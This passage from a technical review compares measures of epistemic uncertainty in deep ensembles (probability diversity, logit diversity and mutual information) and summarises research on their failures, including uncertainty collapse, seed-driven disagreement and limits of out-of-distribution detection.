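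Probability diversity is less dependable in that direction because it requires some members to have positive logits and others negative ones. If each of five slopes is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the chance that all five have the same sign is one in 16. Probability diversity then falls to zero even though the data contain no information about the label, while logit diversity keeps growing as long as the slopes differ. With ten members the chance is one in 512, but members that share an architecture and a training set may agree more often than independent ones.

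The right amount of uncertainty also depends on prior knowledge. Heiss and colleagues note that confident extrapolation may be justified in some directions if the true logits are known to be linear in the input.

Their hypothesis that the usual requirements suit logit diversity better than epistemic uncertainty in classification refers to a list for regression. Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2021), in *NOMU*, proposed that uncertainty about a noiseless function should

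- never be negative
- be zero at the training inputs
- grow with distance from them, including in the gaps between them
- depend most on the features that matter for prediction
- vanish everywhere in the data's range as the training set grows without limit

The fourth requirement means that distance must be learned. In facial expression recognition, for example, a new background colour changes many pixels but should add little uncertainty, while an unfamiliar mouth should add a lot.

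Logit diversity meets the distance requirement fairly well, at least on synthetic data, but it can violate the requirements for familiar inputs. If every training example in some region belongs to class 1, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is best. Ensemble members stop at different large margins depending on how they were trained, and more examples of the same class don't necessarily bring those margins closer together. This may be one reason for the large logit differences that Zhao and colleagues found on familiar ImageNet pictures. Heiss and colleagues offer the hypothesis in a footnote but do not test it.

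### Conflict and ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues raise a different objection in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They say a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, which they represent by a uniform distribution over all possible class probabilities. With two classes, MI for this distribution is only 0.19, against a maximum of 0.69. MI reaches its maximum when half the members give class 1 a probability of 0 and the other half give it a probability of 1. Such an ensemble does not seem to represent complete ignorance, because every member's prediction implies that the label contains no randomness.

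The objection also applies to both probability diversity and logit diversity. Probability diversity is 0.29 for the uniform distribution and 0.5 for the divided ensemble. For logit diversity, the margins have a standard deviation of 1.81 when the probabilities are uniformly distributed, but the standard deviation can be arbitrarily large for a divided ensemble.

Wimmer and colleagues also want the measure to stay the same when the members' probabilities all shift by the same amount. Members at 0.4 and 0.6 have a probability diversity of 0.1, as do members at 0.75 and 0.95, but MI rises from 0.020 to 0.042 and logit diversity from 0.41 to 0.92. Only probability diversity meets the requirement here. If the margins all shifted by the same amount instead, logit diversity would stay the same and the other two would change, so the result of the test depends on whether the shift is applied to probabilities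 or to margins.

Heiss and colleagues reply that probabilities of 0 and 1 far from the data usually result from extrapolation rather than knowledge about the labels. They suggest treating any MI above that of the uniform distribution as high and paying little attention to differences above that threshold. The threshold is ln 2 − 0.5, or 0.19, for two classes and 0.37 for ten.

This answers the objection when members favour different classes, but the same reasoning creates a problem when they agree. If saturation far from the data is not evidence that labels are free of noise, it is not evidence that the members' shared class is right either. Yet MI is close to zero in this case, so the threshold would classify the input as well understood.

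Experiments by Wimmer and colleagues suggest that estimates of epistemic uncertainty depend as much on the method as on the measure. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. With a Laplace approximation, almost only the epistemic part of the uncertainty rose, while with a deep ensemble both the epistemic and aleatoric parts rose. Total uncertainty was roughly five times higher with the Laplace approximation. On real images, MI tended to be low when the training set was very small and accuracy was poor.

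### What differently seeded networks can estimate

The most favourable analysis of ensembles is that of Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They start from the Fisher information, which measures how much a training example reveals about a model's parameters. Its inverse, divided by the number of examples n, gives the variance of the fitted parameters in large samples, and from that follows the variance of each predicted probability. For a Bayesian model, they prove that

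MI ≈ ½ Σ_k Var(p̂_k) / p_k,

where p_k is the true probability of class k and p̂_k its estimate. The variances shrink in proportion to 1/n, so MI does too. Dividing by p_k makes the same variance count for more when the true outcome is nearly certain, because there is more uncertainty left to remove.

The simplest case is a model that estimates one probability p from n examples with identical inputs. The variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n, and the variance of its margin is approximately 1/(np(1 − p)). The next table shows the result for 1,000 examples.

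| True probability of class 1 | Probability diversity | Logit diversity | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.0005 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 0.0005 |

Every row has the same amount of data, yet logit diversity is highest where probability diversity is lowest, and MI is constant. The two spreads therefore rank epistemic uncertainty in opposite orders, even in a well-behaved problem with no distribution shift.

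To connect the formula with deep ensembles, Jain and Bates retrain networks on randomly reweighted versions of the training set. They prove that the MI of such networks approaches the Bayesian value as n grows. This MI splits into a data part, due to the reweighting, and a seed part, due to the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. An ordinary deep ensemble varies only the seed. The first two numeric columns in the table give the slopes, as percentages, of lines fitted across test inputs. For CIFAR-10, for example, the data part was about 11% of the seed part.

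| Dataset | Data part relative to seed part | Ensemble MI relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble MI and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 900 images | 66% | 84% | 0.95 |
| AG News | 37% | 88% | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 30% | 92% | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 98% | 0.94 |

Deep ensembles therefore capture the larger part of the estimate, and Jain and Bates take this as a reason to use them. They add that training more members may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. This makes the seed part an odd measure of ignorance, since we can remove it without learning anything new about the world.

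The proofs also assume that some setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities and that enough data would identify it. Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. The results concern MI and can carry over to logit diversity only where the softmax is not saturated.

### Averaging the disagreement away

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows that averaging over seeds before measuring disagreement can hide that disagreement. Suppose four members give class 1 probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Their MI is 0.37, their probability diversity is 0.4 and their logit diversity is 2.2. If we pair each 0.1 with a 0.9 and average each pair into one larger model, both larger models predict 0.5 and all three measures are zero. The networks and training data are the same, but the disagreement is now within each pair, so comparing the pairs'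 outputs cannot detect it. Kirsch proves that MI between such groups always vanishes as the groups grow, and calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups of 1 to 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on images of house numbers fell, and the AUROC for detecting those images slowly declined.

A similar fall occurs in single networks as they become wider. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, MI decreased with width on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. The AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly, so the ranking did not get worse as disagreement fell.

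Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over many internal parts and so acts as an ensemble itself. To test this, he cut ten sub-networks out of one wide network, choosing them to fit the training data and differ as much as possible. They recovered most of the MI of a separately trained ensemble. But he had selected the sub-networks to differ, and he says the result does not prove the mechanism.

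He also relates the collapse to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which he says all members converge to the same function. The formula of Kobayashi and colleagues contradicts this, because the random initial function leaves a positive variance away from the training inputs. The members converge to the same function only if their initial outputs are also the same.

The collapse affects both spreads in explicit groups. Kirsch's measurements don't show whether the same is true of wide networks, because MI falls whether the members' logits become more similar or the members become more confident of the same class.

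*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a comparable collapse in graph neural networks of ordinary size. Ensemble members agreed even under covariate shift, where errors grew, and ensembling improved the negative log-likelihood by less than 3%.

### A label the training data cannot reveal

None of these experiments had a known true value to compare with the disagreement. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem that has one:

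1. Inputs take only two values, 0 and 1, and every training example has the input 0.
2. Nature tosses a hidden fair coin J once.
3. At input 0, each label is a separate fair coin toss that has nothing to do with J.
4. At input 1, every label equals J.
5. The model must predict the label at input 1.

The training labels contain no information about J, so the MI between J and the label at input 1 stays at ln 2, or 0.69, however many training examples one collects. All of this uncertainty is epistemic, because anyone who knew J could predict the label with certainty. A single labelled example at input 1 would remove it.

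Young concludes that identifying epistemic uncertainty with MI contradicts defining it as the uncertainty that more training data would remove, although both are common. He proposes separating uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

The difference is gradual in practice. If a share η of the training examples comes from input 1, the expected MI after n examples is (1 − η)ⁿ × 0.69. For η = 0.001, it is still 0.42 after 500 examples but below 0.005 after 5,000.

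Young then proves that ensemble disagreement can vanish while the true MI stays positive. The theorem covers networks trained to make predictions from a dataset, using many simulated datasets that each have their own J. The best prediction at input 1 is 0.5, because J is 0 half the time. Every successfully trained member predicts this, so the members agree even though J is still uncertain.

He tested this with a noisy version in which labels at input 1 differ from J 10% of the time. The true MI is 0.37. An ensemble whose members each committed to one value of J would predict 0.1 or 0.9 and reproduce this MI exactly. In ensembles of eight trained networks, MI fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Around a probability of 0.5, the final MI corresponds to a logit diversity of about 0.05, compared with 2.2 for the committed members. The softmax is steepest at 0.5, so saturation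 does not explain the low MI, and measuring the logits does not help.

The members of an ordinary deep ensemble train on the same dataset, so their disagreement can depend on their starting weights. In the original problem, suppose the margin is d = wx + b. Every training input is x = 0, so w has no effect on the loss and training never changes it. If the members' starting weights have standard deviation α, their logit diversity at x = 1 is also α. With many members and b = 0, MI at x = 1 is about 0.001 for α = 0.1 and 0.56 for α = 10, while the true value is 0.69 in both cases.

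Young proves the general version for linear regression with more weights than examples. The variance of the members' outputs at an input x is α²‖x⊥‖², where α is a training setting and x⊥ is the part of x in directions that no training input covers. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ²‖x⊥‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore off by a factor of (α/τ)², which depends on the training setting. Simulated ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

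This result is a smaller problem for detection than for measurement. The factor is the same for every input, so in this model ranking inputs by the spread of raw outputs gives the same order as ranking them by the correct variance. If those outputs were logits, ranking by probability diversity could give a different order, because rescaling the logits changes how close each input's probabilities are to 0 or 1. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) likewise attributes the disagreement in deep ensembles to random initialisation, and notes that converting their predictions into sets of probabilities afterwards does not change that source.

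### Unfamiliar inputs on which the members agree

Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty might not detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that nothing in a classifier's training requires it to learn features that distinguish a new class from the classes it was trained on. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dog features overlapped heavily with the cat features, and a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537. Any score computed from such features has the same problem, including logit diversity and probability diversity if every ensemble member learns a similar overlap.

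They add a limiting argument about epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior over the weights narrows to a point, and disagreement disappears. Unfamiliar inputs still exist, so the absence of epistemic uncertainty cannot mean that an input is familiar. In their experiment, a last-layer Laplace approximation learned to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until its performance was close to that of a single network.

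Young's construction limits this argument, because a posterior narrows only as far as the data determine the weights. In the linear example above, unlimited data at input 0 do not reduce the spread at input 1. Disagreement can therefore persist on inputs that differ from the training data in a direction the data do not constrain. It disappears on new inputs that differ only in directions the data constrain, such as a dog that a network represents as a cat.

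An ambiguous picture can also be mistaken for an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, and confidence-based scores separated these familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. MI and probability diversity avoid this error if the members agree that a picture is ambiguous, but logit diversity also requires their margins to agree.

Li and colleagues considered adding an "anything else" class, but it worked only when the unfamiliar training examples resembled those encountered later. They also advise deciding whether the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble given scans from a new hospital should often classify them correctly rather than reject them, and good training makes its members agree on such scans. A low value of either spread therefore doesn't show that an input is familiar, and a threshold is only as reliable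 as its test on the kind of shift it is meant to detect.
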